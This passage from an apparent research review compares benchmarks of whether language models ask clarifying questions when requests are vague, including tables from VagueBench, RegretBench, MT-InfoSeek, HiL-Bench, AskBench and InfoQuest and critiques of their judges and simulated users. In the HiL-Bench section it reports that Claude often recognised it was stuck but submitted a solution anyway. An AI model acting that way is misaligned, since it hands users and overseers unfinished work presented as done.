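The right penalty for a question depends on the user. Zhang and Choi note that some people value speed most and others value carefulness, and that high-stakes work justifies more questions. REVOIR lets the user set the penalty. In the tests with ambiguous questions, a message had no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty then rose steadily to 1 at twice that limit. With a 100-word limit for the assistant, a 125-word question had a penalty of 0.25.

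Benchmarks usually set one cost for everybody, and the choice can decide which model wins. In RegretBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right reading 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, but Gemini had higher costs and penalties, so both earned a reward of about 0.66. The table shows what the rewards would have been if RegretBench had weighted tokens differently and the models had behaved the same way.

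| Weight on tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Original | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Twice the original | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The differences are small and don't all favor the same model. Gemini suits a user who wants the right answer and doesn't mind reading more, while GPT-4.1 suits a user in a hurry. Ta and colleagues accept that other applications may need different weights, and that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

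A benchmark can instead report results for a range of penalties. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 1 and subtracted α for every question or correction, so a question had to raise correctness by at least α to be worth asking. They compared the methods at many values of α, using each method's best settings at each value. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR scored highest at every α above 0.008, but another method did when α was 0. Readers can choose the α that suits their use and see which method scores highest there.

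Testing an assistant with a full range of penalties for asking questions doesn't show whether it adjusts to the person it is talking to. REVOIR did adjust to the situation by asking fewer questions when users could correct its answers. Its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for the other methods compared. But REVOIR receives the penalty as a number, and ordinary users don't supply one. They write that they have a train to catch, or that the laptop is for a job they can't get wrong. A benchmark could add such a sentence to otherwise identical requests and check whether the assistant asks fewer questions when the user is in a hurry and more when a mistake would be serious.

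## What tested models do

When a request leaves something out, tested models usually answer anyway. If the instructions push them to ask, many ask the wrong questions or stop too soon, and a few keep asking long after they have enough information. Most of the results come from 2026. The newest models in the main tests, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were available by April of that year, and stronger ones have come out since.

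### Whether to ask

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on VagueBench without encouraging them to ask questions. The models received 250 intent-vague requests, which keep the details but hide the aim, and 250 fully vague ones, which hide most of both. The table shows how often each model's first message was a question.

| Model | Intent-vague requests | Fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
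| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 4 of the intent-vague requests and 27 of the fully vague ones, which hide the details as well as the intent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 22 and 21, so hiding the details made almost no difference to how often it asked. GPT-oss-120B is about fifteen times as large as Qwen3-8B but asked only slightly more often.

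The second column is the stronger evidence, because a model can often infer the aim of an intent-vague request from its details. A request like "Help me work on this article" provides much less information, yet GPT-5.4 still answered about nine in ten such requests straight away.

Models had low ask rates on AmbigQA as well as VagueBench. AmbigQA is a set of factual questions, some of which have several valid readings. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on it, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions, and three other models did so on roughly 1%.

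A system prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask clarifying questions made it ask more often, on complete requests as well as vague ones. The table shows how many of the 250 requests of each kind it answered with a question.

| | Complete requests | Intent-vague requests | Fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 4 (1.6%) | 4 (1.6%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| With the prompt | 107 (42.8%) | 96 (38.4%) | 118 (47.2%) |

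With the prompt, the model asked about more of the complete requests than of the intent-vague ones, but differences of four or five percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. The safest reading is that the prompt made the model ask about two requests in five, more or less regardless of what they left out. Uncertainty of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that uses an estimate of uncertainty to decide when to ask, made the model ask more often, but again at similar rates. It asked about 56.4% of the complete requests, 58.8% of the intent-vague ones and 62.4% of the fully vague ones.

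The extra questions weren't very good either. On intent-vague requests, the prompted model recovered 0.22 hidden items per turn, or about one for every four or five questions. The questions improved the answers mainly where a lot was missing. Coverage F1 rose from 38% to 50% on fully vague requests, but only from 49% to 52% on intent-vague ones and from 58% to 59% on complete ones.

### What to ask

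MT-InfoSeek can test which questions a model chooses separately from whether it is willing to ask any. Its logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, for example that Alice is pleasant if she is both jittery and worried, and the model has to work out whether Alice has some other attribute. In the conversations, Huang and colleagues tell the model that the facts are insufficient and that it must ask before it answers.

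Before any conversation, the models had to state how many facts were missing from each problem. On average, they mistook only 0.6% of the incomplete problems for complete ones. That figure doesn't show how often they would report missing facts in a complete problem. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

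Naming the missing facts was even harder. The table compares these two tasks with the full conversation. Its last two rows show final sufficiency, Huang and colleagues' term for how often a model had enough information to settle the answer by the time it gave one.

| Result on the logic problems | One fact missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 states the right number | 93.5% | 50.0% | 25.5% |
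| Gemini 3.1 Pro names exactly the right facts | 47.5% | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 has enough information when it answers | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro has enough information when it answers | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |

Telling models how many facts were missing helped only a little. With two facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash named the right pair in 22.0% of problems without this help and 34.5% with it. In one test, GPT-5 was told that exactly one fact was missing and still picked the wrong one 41.5% of the time. Poor reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Qwen3.5-27B solved all the logic problems when it had every fact, but with three facts missing it collected enough information only 71% of the time.

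GPT-5 was poor at saying how much information was missing, yet it nearly always gathered enough by asking a question, reading the reply and asking again. Mistakes therefore matter less in a conversation than in a plan made in advance. Huang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the first question failed to find a needed fact but the second found one. For 12 of 14 models, these conversations ended with enough information almost as often as those with a good first question, within five percentage points. The comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question also failed, so it shows that a single bad question does little harm, but not that models usually recover.

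Models also did better when they could spread the same number of questions over several turns instead of sending them all at once. A test that allows only one message before the answer, like the strict version of AskBench, therefore makes it harder to choose the right questions.

The ranking of models depends on the subject. In the gene-regulation problems, the model has to predict which stable state a network of genes will reach, and it may ask whether particular genes start on or off. When four genes' values were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information in 90.6% of the tasks and GPT-5 in 62.8%, whereas GPT-5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in logic.

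Huang and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning before the first question for two things. One was a general remark such as "more information is needed". The other was whether the facts the model considered asking about were the ones it needed. In the logic problems, general remarks had practically no connection with later success. A better selection of facts did. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of needed facts multiplied the odds of ending with enough information by

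e^0.528 ≈ 1.7,

after adjustment for the model and the difficulty of the problem.

The order of questions matters in the medical problems, because whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the right order reached the correct recommendation more often, even among conversations that collected every necessary fact. The order itself may not be the cause, since a model that has learned the diagnostic pathway will tend both to follow it and to interpret the findings correctly.

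The game Twenty Questions can be used to test how well models ask questions separately from how well they use the replies. GPT-5 identified 54% of 111 common animals, places and foods and 42% of 200 other objects within the limit. Early questions ruled out most candidates, but models often struggled to tell the last few similar ones apart. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished transcript and asked each to name the hidden object, the stronger models were right more often. Some failures therefore came from not making full use of the replies.

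### Asking during work

In HiL-Bench, an agent has to notice missing information while working on a task. Trinh and colleagues tested four models on 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks, counting a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. They tested each model under two conditions, one with all the missing information supplied and one where the model could get it only through the ask_human() tool.

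| Model and domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved (recall) | Relevant questions (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
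| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but solved only 39% of the tasks, because one unresolved gap is supposed to make a solution fail. A task has 3.8 gaps on average. If Claude resolved each one independently with a probability of 0.612, it would resolve them all in about

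0.612^3.8 ≈ 15%

of attempts, and at least once in three attempts on

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ ≈ 39%

of tasks, which is almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 only about 1%, compared with the 17.3% it achieved. Its useful questions must have been concentrated in certain tasks, or some of its guesses were lucky.

GPT-5.4 and Claude had the same precision on the database tasks, meaning their questions were about equally relevant, but GPT-5.4 resolved far fewer gaps. On the software tasks, Claude's problem was irrelevant questions, which made up roughly three quarters of those it asked. No model resolved more than 37% of the software gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have so much knowledge of common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice without detecting that the task needs a different one.

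A language model classified more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the causes differed by model family. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on false beliefs. In the database tasks, about three quarters or more of their tool errors were calls to the right tool with the wrong values. Access to ask_human() barely changed this, presumably because a model won't call it unless it detects that information is missing.

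Claude was more aware of its difficulties but often didn't act on them. The classification's alignment category covers failures such as misjudging one's own progress. In 45% of its alignment failures on the database tasks, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted a solution anyway.

Gemini changed most when it could ask questions. Without ask_human(), most of its tool failures on the database tasks were steps it never completed. With the tool, that share fell by 38 percentage points, and the share that were calls with wrong values rose by 44. Its failures didn't shift this way on the software tasks. All these percentages are shares of failures, so a fall in one kind doesn't mean that the model failed less often overall.

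### When to stop

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made opposite mistakes in the logic problems with three missing facts. Gemini answered too early in 62% of the conversations. GPT-5 did so in 4.5%, but in 81.5% it kept asking questions after it had enough information. It asked 4.7 questions on average, although three well-chosen ones would always have been enough.

Gemini's final answers were right 69.8% of the time, which hides most of the problem. The answer to a logic problem is true or false, so a model with enough information in 38% of conversations that tossed a coin in the rest would be right in

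38% + 62% / 2 = 69%.

RegretBench deducts points for long conversations, which makes stopping more important. Ta and colleagues tested models on factual questions with a cooperative user and a limit of five questions. The table shows five of the results. A normalised regret of 0 would mean the model matched the reference planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering at once.

| Model | Right reading | Questions per conversation | Normalised regret |
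|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret of all the models, but it still missed more than half of the possible benefit of asking questions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the correct interpretation equally often, but Llama asked almost one more question per conversation and lost nearly all of that benefit.

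K2-Think V2's extreme figure comes more from the length of its output than from over-asking. It asked about three times as many questions as Gemini but used 33 times as many tokens. A user who never saw the extra text would find the model much less tiresome than its score indicates.

Asking questions helped even less in product search. Ta and colleagues tested three models on requests that several products could satisfy. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99 and Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07, so by this measure both did about as well as if they had recommended a product immediately. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 2.9 questions per conversation and had a regret of 2.01, considerably worse than not asking.

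Difficult users made the problem worse. Qwen 3.5 Flash had a normalised regret of 0.75 with the cooperative user and 1.00 with the contradictory one, so its additional questions had no overall benefit. Its average reward fell by 0.17 points. Deductions for longer conversations accounted for 0.09 of that, and the rest came from more wrong readings and higher penalties. Llama 4 Maverick's regret rose less, from 0.74 to 0.85.

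### InfoQuest's ranking from early 2025

An assistant in InfoQuest can't stop too early, because it can't end the conversation. De Oliveira and colleagues ran twelve models and model variants three times each in early 2025. The models are all old now, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest. These are six of the results.

| Model | Return (maximum 5) | Turns (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
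| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 7.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.24 | 8.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.22 | 8.24 |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.03 | 8.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.63 | 9.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.56 | 9.20 |

The models' ranking doesn't follow general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, finished behind Falcon3-7B, a small open model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with extra reasoning before each message (4.38) as without it (4.39).

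These results seem hard to reconcile with VagueBench's ask rates. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied an average of 3.56 of the five checklist items in InfoQuest but asked clarifying questions about only 1% of VagueBench's vague requests.

The rules of the two tests explain much of the difference. VagueBench's ask rate counts only the first message, while an InfoQuest assistant that opens with a list of tips still has up to nine more turns. The simulated user's hints can also help the assistant, as can checklist items that call for advice. Llama could therefore have got much of its return without asking anything, as GPT-4o-mini seems to have done in the influencer's conversation.

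More turns don't guarantee a full score. When de Oliveira and colleagues let Falcon3-7B continue for 30 turns, its return levelled off below five. They also predicted that larger models would score better overall but wouldn't be more likely to seek information unless their training encouraged it. The open models' ask rates in VagueBench fit that prediction.

### A habit of answering or a lack of skill

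Models may fail to ask clarifying questions because training has given them a habit of answering at once, or because they can't identify what to ask. The difference matters to developers because a better instruction might correct the habit but wouldn't supply the missing skill.

Zhang and colleagues favour habit as the explanation for models' failure to ask questions. Developers train assistants largely on single exchanges and reward direct answers, so a model that pauses to ask a question gets less reward. In their view, the prompting experiment shows that the ability to ask is "suppressed rather than absent". The experiment shows that Qwen can ask, but it doesn't show where the habit came from, since it changed only the prompt and not the training.

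The instruction got Qwen to ask questions, but it asked about complete requests as often as vague ones, so habit is probably not the whole explanation. After special training, the same model asked about roughly 90% of the vague requests and 5% of the complete ones, which shows that their wording contains enough clues to tell them apart.

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in four of the benchmarks, which makes it possible to see how much one model's behaviour changes with the situation.

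| Test | Encouragement to ask | What Gemini 3.1 Pro did |
|---|---|---|
| VagueBench, fully vague requests | None | Asked first in 3.6% of conversations |
| RegretBench, factual questions | Up to five questions allowed | Asked 1.4 questions per conversation |
| HiL-Bench, database tasks | A tool for asking | Resolved 59% of the gaps |
| HiL-Bench, software tasks | A tool for asking | Resolved 36% of the gaps |
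| MT-InfoSeek, logic, three facts missing | A statement that the facts are insufficient | Had enough information in 38% of conversations |
| MT-InfoSeek, gene regulation, four values missing | A statement that the facts are insufficient | Had enough information in 91% of conversations |

The first two rows suggest that habit affects how often a model asks, since Gemini hardly ever asked in VagueBench but asked more than one question per conversation in RegretBench. The benchmarks also use different requests, though. For RegretBench, Ta and colleagues kept only requests whose wording shows that they are ambiguous, so Gemini may have found the ambiguity easier to notice.

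Gemini had a similar reminder in the last two rows, but it did well with genes and badly with logic. A general reluctance to ask would have hurt it in both, so the gap suggests a difference in skill. Gemini was probably better at working out which genes mattered than which facts about Alice mattered.

GPT-5-mini reliably asked for missing information in arithmetic problems, where the gap is plain. Huang and colleagues gave it equations with up to four values missing and a list of the variables it could ask about, but didn't remind it that the information was insufficient. It collected enough information in at least 99.8% of the problems and almost never asked more questions than it needed. In the harder logic and gene-regulation problems, removing the reminder from the prompts lowered final sufficiency.

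In HiL-Bench, the GPT models seldom noticed gaps in the information they had, which looks like a lack of skill. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, which looks more like habit.

Habit probably explains most of the failure to ask questions in ordinary chat, where models aren't prompted to ask. Lack of skill explains more of what goes wrong once a model starts asking. A fixed question budget like Zhang and Choi's would separate the two causes more cleanly, because the result would depend only on which requests the model chose to ask about, not on its willingness to ask.

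Newer models may already be much better at asking the right questions. In Pan and Wang's design scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 found nearly all the facts it needed. But its task was to find out what the client wanted, so the result doesn't show whether it would ask anything if somebody just wrote "Help me work on this article".

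## Whether the scores measure question asking

A low score can result from an assistant's poor questions or from a fault in the test. The list of hidden items may include things that nobody needs to know, the judge may misread a good question, and the simulated user may reveal too much or too little. Even if all three work, the score is only useful if better questions lead to better answers and if assistants that do well with a simulated user also do well with people. The benchmarks differ widely in how many of these points their developers have tested.

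### The list of hidden items

In VagueBench, language models decide which intents and details each request contains, so a mistake at this stage affects every later score. Zhang and colleagues had two graduate students and GLM-5, the model that does this labelling, extract the items from the same 50 complete queries independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

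kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model agreed with the two students nearly as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.81, compared with 0.87 between the students.

These values don't quite fit the description of the test, though. Zhang and colleagues describe combining everything the three annotators extracted into one pool and recording who had extracted each item. Suppose that the pool has 100 items, that all three annotators extracted 94 of them, and that each annotator alone extracted another two. Any two annotators then agree on 96 items: the 94 that they both extracted and the two that only the third one did. But each of them extracted 96% of the pool, so chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3%, and

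kappa = (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48.

If each item in the pool came from at least one of the three annotators, at least one of the three kappas would have to be 0.5 or lower. All three are higher, so the pool must have included candidates that none of the annotators extracted, and Zhang and colleagues call it a "candidate-set pool" in their table of results. The kappas therefore depend partly on how obviously wrong those extra candidates were. The labels are probably good, but the test may have been easier than finding every item from scratch.

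The students also labelled 50 turns from finished conversations to check the model that records which items a reply revealed. The model's kappa was 0.80 with one student and 0.79 with the other, compared with 0.84 between the students. This agreement supports the figure for items recovered per turn, which depends on reading replies in this way. It supports coverage F1 less strongly, because that score depends on reading final answers, which the students didn't label.

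Zhao and colleagues reviewed 100 AskBench items, 50 from the half with missing details and 50 from the half with false claims. In the first group, 90% of the checklists were complete or had only minor issues, and 88% were clear enough to verify objectively. Both figures were 98% in the second group. Severe failures, which are items that failed at least three of the five criteria, made up 4% of the first group and 2% of the second. Zhao and colleagues don't say who reviewed the items or how often two reviewers agreed.

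The five criteria were natural wording, completeness, objectivity, an unchanged meaning, and consistency between the request and the checklist. None of them covers whether every item on the list is necessary. One published checklist, for a question about a young boy with a swollen abdomen, has six items, including his exact age, his gestational age at birth, where he comes from, and whether his diet is short of protein or of calories in general. The diet probably matters a great deal for the diagnosis and the gestational age probably doesn't, but an assistant has to ask about both to get credit for coverage.

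HiL-Bench guards more strictly against unnecessary items by requiring that models almost always fail a task when they can't ask about its gaps. In MT-InfoSeek's logic problems, software confirms that each hidden fact can change the answer.

### The judge

HiL-Bench also has the best-documented judge, the language model behind the ask_human() tool. Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two annotators, who labelled agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each gap, and a third who settled disagreements. The judge's precision was 97%, so 3% of the questions it accepted were irrelevant. Its recall was 91%, so it rejected 9% of the relevant questions. Trinh and colleagues don't say how many questions the test included.

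They say they set a higher target for precision because rejecting valid questions undermines the benchmark, while accepting irrelevant ones only inflates scores a little. But this is an argument for high recall, since recall falls when the judge rejects valid questions.

Wrong rejections add up because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task, and a task has 3.8 gaps on average. Suppose an ideal agent asks one good question about each gap and never rephrases a question that the judge rejects. If the rejections are independent, it gets all the answers in about

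0.91^3.8 ≈ 70%

of its attempts. For tasks where the judge's recall was below 80%, Trinh and colleagues added more sample questions and retested until it reached at least 85%. With a recall of 85%, the ideal agent would succeed in about 54% of its attempts. An agent can rephrase a rejected question, so the real effect is smaller. These errors are also too rare to explain the results so far, because the best model resolved only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. They could matter for future agents that ask nearly perfect questions.

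Zhao and colleagues compared AskBench's judge with two other language models, not with people. The three models judged 50 conversations about missing details. Each pair agreed on 96% to 98% of the decisions about whether the final answer was correct, but on only 60% to 80% of the checklist assessments made while the assistant was still asking. Coverage depends on the checklist assessments, so AskBench's accuracy figures are more trustworthy than its coverage figures. When a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, judged three of the tested assistants, their ranking stayed the same.

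Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned causes of failure to more than 3,600 HiL-Bench runs. When it repeated the task, its answers agreed with a kappa of 0.928, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily correct. Trinh and colleagues spot-checked its decisions against human judgment but don't report an agreement figure for those checks.

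De Oliveira and colleagues left the comparison of InfoQuest's judge with human judgments to future work. This omission is serious because the return consists entirely of the judge's verdicts. Human labels for a few hundred verdicts would show whether the judge is too generous. An overly generous judge could explain GPT-4o-mini's high average despite its poor conversation with the influencer.

Such a comparison is possible even for question quality, which is more subjective than a yes/no item. In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate clarifying questions for web searches, using varied prompts to imitate a group of annotators. They report that these ratings correlated highly with those of crowd workers. When they used the questions in actual searches, the question-writing method rated best for clarity and usefulness also led to the best search results,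 which is further evidence that the ratings measure something useful.

### Audits of the simulated user

InfoQuest instructs its simulated user to reveal at most one piece of information per reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), a study of image requests, shows how well a language model follows such an instruction. The study starts with detailed descriptions of photographs, hides one to 15 details from each, and turns the rest into a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description, then writes its own description for an image generator. The assistant's score is the share of the hidden details that its description contains.

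The simulated user should answer only what the assistant asks, one detail at a time. Pranav M R and colleagues audited 667 of its answers to each of two assistants. They had trained one assistant with a patient user, who answers every question, and the other with an impatient one, who may stop at any point. Both assistants talked to the patient user during the audit.

| Result of the audit | Assistant trained with a patient user | Assistant trained with an impatient user |
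|---|---|---|
| Average number of hidden details in a reply | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Share of replies that revealed at least two | 31% | 20% |
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details that the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |

Compliance was much less consistent than the average of 1.06 suggests. If 31% of the answers contain at least two details, they account for at least 0.62 of the 1.06. At most 44% of the answers can then contain exactly one detail, so at least 25% contain none. The simulated user often revealed too much or nothing at all, and the two roughly cancelled out in the average.

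Nearly all the extra details were still on the subject of the question. One photograph shows a caution sign, and the hidden details include its weathered surface, its black outline, and the horse and buggy on it. The question "What does the sign look like?" covers all three without naming any of them, and a natural answer would mention more than one. The simulated user therefore followed the rule against volunteering information but exceeded the limit of one detail.

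So the number of hidden items an assistant finds mostly reflects what it asked about, but the number of turns it needs is a less reliable measure of how precisely it asks. InfoQuest's limit may leak in the same way, since it is also only an instruction in a prompt. HiL-Bench's limit can't, because ask_human() returns the stored answer for one gap instead of generating a reply.

The same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, played the user and did the audit, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Pranav M R and colleagues audited only the trained assistants, so the results don't show whether the simulated user was equally generous to the untrained one.

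Zhao and colleagues tested AskBench's simulated user by having two other models produce the replies in the same 50 conversations. The choice of model made little difference on two measures. Semantic similarity was about 0.65 for each model, and the preservation of numbers was between 0.69 and 0.71. But if the second measure is what its name suggests, the replies lost or changed about three in ten numbers, which would be a problem in a mathematics question.

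A simulated user can also lose track of some of its goals. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the goals in a separate list, which the model playing the user updates before it writes each message. It also scores the simulated user with yes/no questions in four areas: staying faithful to the facts, following instructions, pursuing all its goals and keeping to the required format. A conversation passes an area only if it meets every criterion in that area. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so one weak area lowers it considerably.

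Zheng and colleagues tested their method on customer-service tasks, using the same Qwen3 agent to serve the customer each time. The table shows the results when they changed only how the simulated customer worked.

| Tasks | Simulated customer | Score for the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Ordinary prompt | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| Retail | ARGUS | 91.3% | 64.4% |
| Airline | Ordinary prompt | 75.1% | 47.2% |
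| Airline | ARGUS | 87.0% | 42.4% |

The agent's success rate rose by 14 percentage points on the retail tasks and fell by about five on the airline tasks, although the agent didn't change. The choice of model to play the customer had a larger effect. With the ordinary prompt, the agent completed 32.6% of the retail tasks when Gemma 3 27B played the customer and 56.0% when Qwen3 32B did. Many of the differences between assistants in clarifying-question benchmarks are smaller than this gap of 23.4 percentage points.

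The agent's success rate is also a poor measure of the simulated user's quality. Zheng and colleagues point out that a customer who reveals everything too early makes the agent's job easier. They report that their score agrees closely with human judgment, though the same Qwen3 model serves as both judge and agent. A similar checklist for InfoQuest could cover whether the lonely student revealed at most one fact per reply, stayed in character and invented nothing.

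Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also score the simulated user separately in *PersonaChatBench*, which tests 20 models on tasks such as health consultations and travel planning. They check whether the simulated user kept to its persona and to the facts it could draw on. They wait until the user has expressed a need and the assistant has had a chance to respond before judging whether the assistant met it. In a clarifying-question benchmark, the same rule would keep an assistant from losing points for missing a budget it had asked about but was never told.

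### Coverage and correct answers

If AskBench's hidden items are necessary, assistants that find more of them should give more correct answers. The table compares the two figures for requests with missing details. FATA is a prompt that tells a model to ask for missing information first. Zhao and colleagues presumably used it with the same small Qwen model they trained.

| Assistant | Resolved every item (coverage) | Answered correctly |
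|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 33.2% |
| FATA prompt | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to ask for missing details | 67.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to correct false claims | 80.7% | 61.7% |

At least 56.7 − 12.4 = 44.3% of Gemini's conversations ended with a correct answer and an unresolved item. Its accuracy in the conversations with an incomplete checklist was therefore at least

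44.3 / (100 − 12.4) = 51%.

Random guessing can't explain this, because only some of the source questions are multiple-choice, and a random choice among four options is right only 25% of the time. The mathematics questions mostly have no options. Gemini must often have worked out the answer from what was left of the request, or from some of the missing details without the others. Many checklists therefore contain at least one item that a strong model doesn't need.

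The missing details did matter overall, though. Gemini averaged 93% on the original test sets and 36 percentage points less on the vaguer requests, so good questions could recover a lot of accuracy. Gemini still found or inferred enough to answer more than half of the vaguer requests correctly, even though its coverage of 12% makes it look almost incapable of finding what it needs.

Coverage is a poor guide to which of two different models will answer better. Qwen2.5 7B had higher coverage than Gemini but much lower accuracy, because it has less knowledge. A comparison within one model is fairer. If FATA did run on the same Qwen model, its prompt raised coverage by 29 percentage points and accuracy by 16, which suggests that the extra information helped. The two trained versions are harder to interpret. The one trained to ask for missing details also improved from 65% to 94% on medical questions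 that had no missing details, so its higher accuracy on vague requests may come partly from better medical answers.

The link is even weaker in the half of AskBench with false claims. The model trained to correct such claims corrected all of them in 89% of conversations but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Gemini did so in 75% of conversations and answered 84% of the questions correctly.

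Gemini's accuracy on these requests fell from 84% to 1% in the strict version of AskBench, where the first message may contain only questions. Gemini answered in its first message in 387 of 400 conversations, which counts as a failure. It still corrected all the false claims in 73.5% of conversations, nearly as many as before. The 1% accuracy therefore measures whether Gemini followed the format and hardly reflects its ability to notice false claims.

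Running the same assistant without letting it ask anything can show how much of its score comes from guessing. In the image study, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it asked one question per detail and 14.8% when it asked none, so it could have got about half of its score by guessing. For the assistant trained with a patient user, the figures were 78.2% and 13.6%. Training hadn't made it better at guessing, so its improvement came from the conversation.

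An agent should fail a HiL-Bench task unless it resolves every gap, so scores for question asking should be closely linked to task success. The table shows results for all seven models on Trinh and colleagues' full leaderboard. "Solved" means the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database: gaps resolved | Database: Ask-F1 | Database: solved | Software: gaps resolved | Software: Ask-F1 | Software: solved |
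|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 57% | 39% | 35% | 30% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 44% | 35% | 36% | 41% | 5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 55% | 31% | 33% | 27% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 32% | 17% | 27% | 36% | 1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22% | 28% | 14% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22% | 22% | 9% | 35% | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 14% | 22% | 5% | 24% | 33% | 2% |

On the database tasks, models that resolved more gaps solved more tasks. Ask-F1 is less closely related to success because it also penalizes irrelevant questions. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same Ask-F1, but GLM-5.1 solved about twice as many tasks. GLM-5.1 asked many irrelevant questions but resolved more than half of the gaps, while GPT-5.4 asked fewer questions and missed most of them.

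Ask-F1 is a poor guide to which agents solve the software tasks. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest score but solved 1% of the tasks, while Claude and GLM-5.1 scored lower and solved 9%. That is only about two and 14 tasks out of 150, so the exact order could easily change. Still, the share of tasks solved is the better measure of whether an agent will finish the job, and Ask-F1 is more useful for judging how much trouble the agent causes along the way.

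Training provides better evidence that asking well leads to success. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that depended only on its questions, not on whether its solution worked. On 30 new database tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks it solved rose from 11% to 24%. On 30 new software tasks, its Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved rose from 1% to 7%. The samples are small, but success rose in both domains.

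### Simulated users and real people

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant with people, so the same two assistants can be compared in both settings. In a preregistered study, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, one at a time, up to 15. Half of the rounds used the untrained Qwen3-8B model and half used the version trained with a patient user.

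The trained assistant also did better with people. Pranav M R and colleagues used numerical representations of the text and images to measure how similar the final description and image were to the originals. The trained assistant improved the similarity more than the untrained one on all four measures. The difference was clearest when participants had answered three to five questions and wasn't significant when they had answered none or one, which again suggests that the questions caused it.

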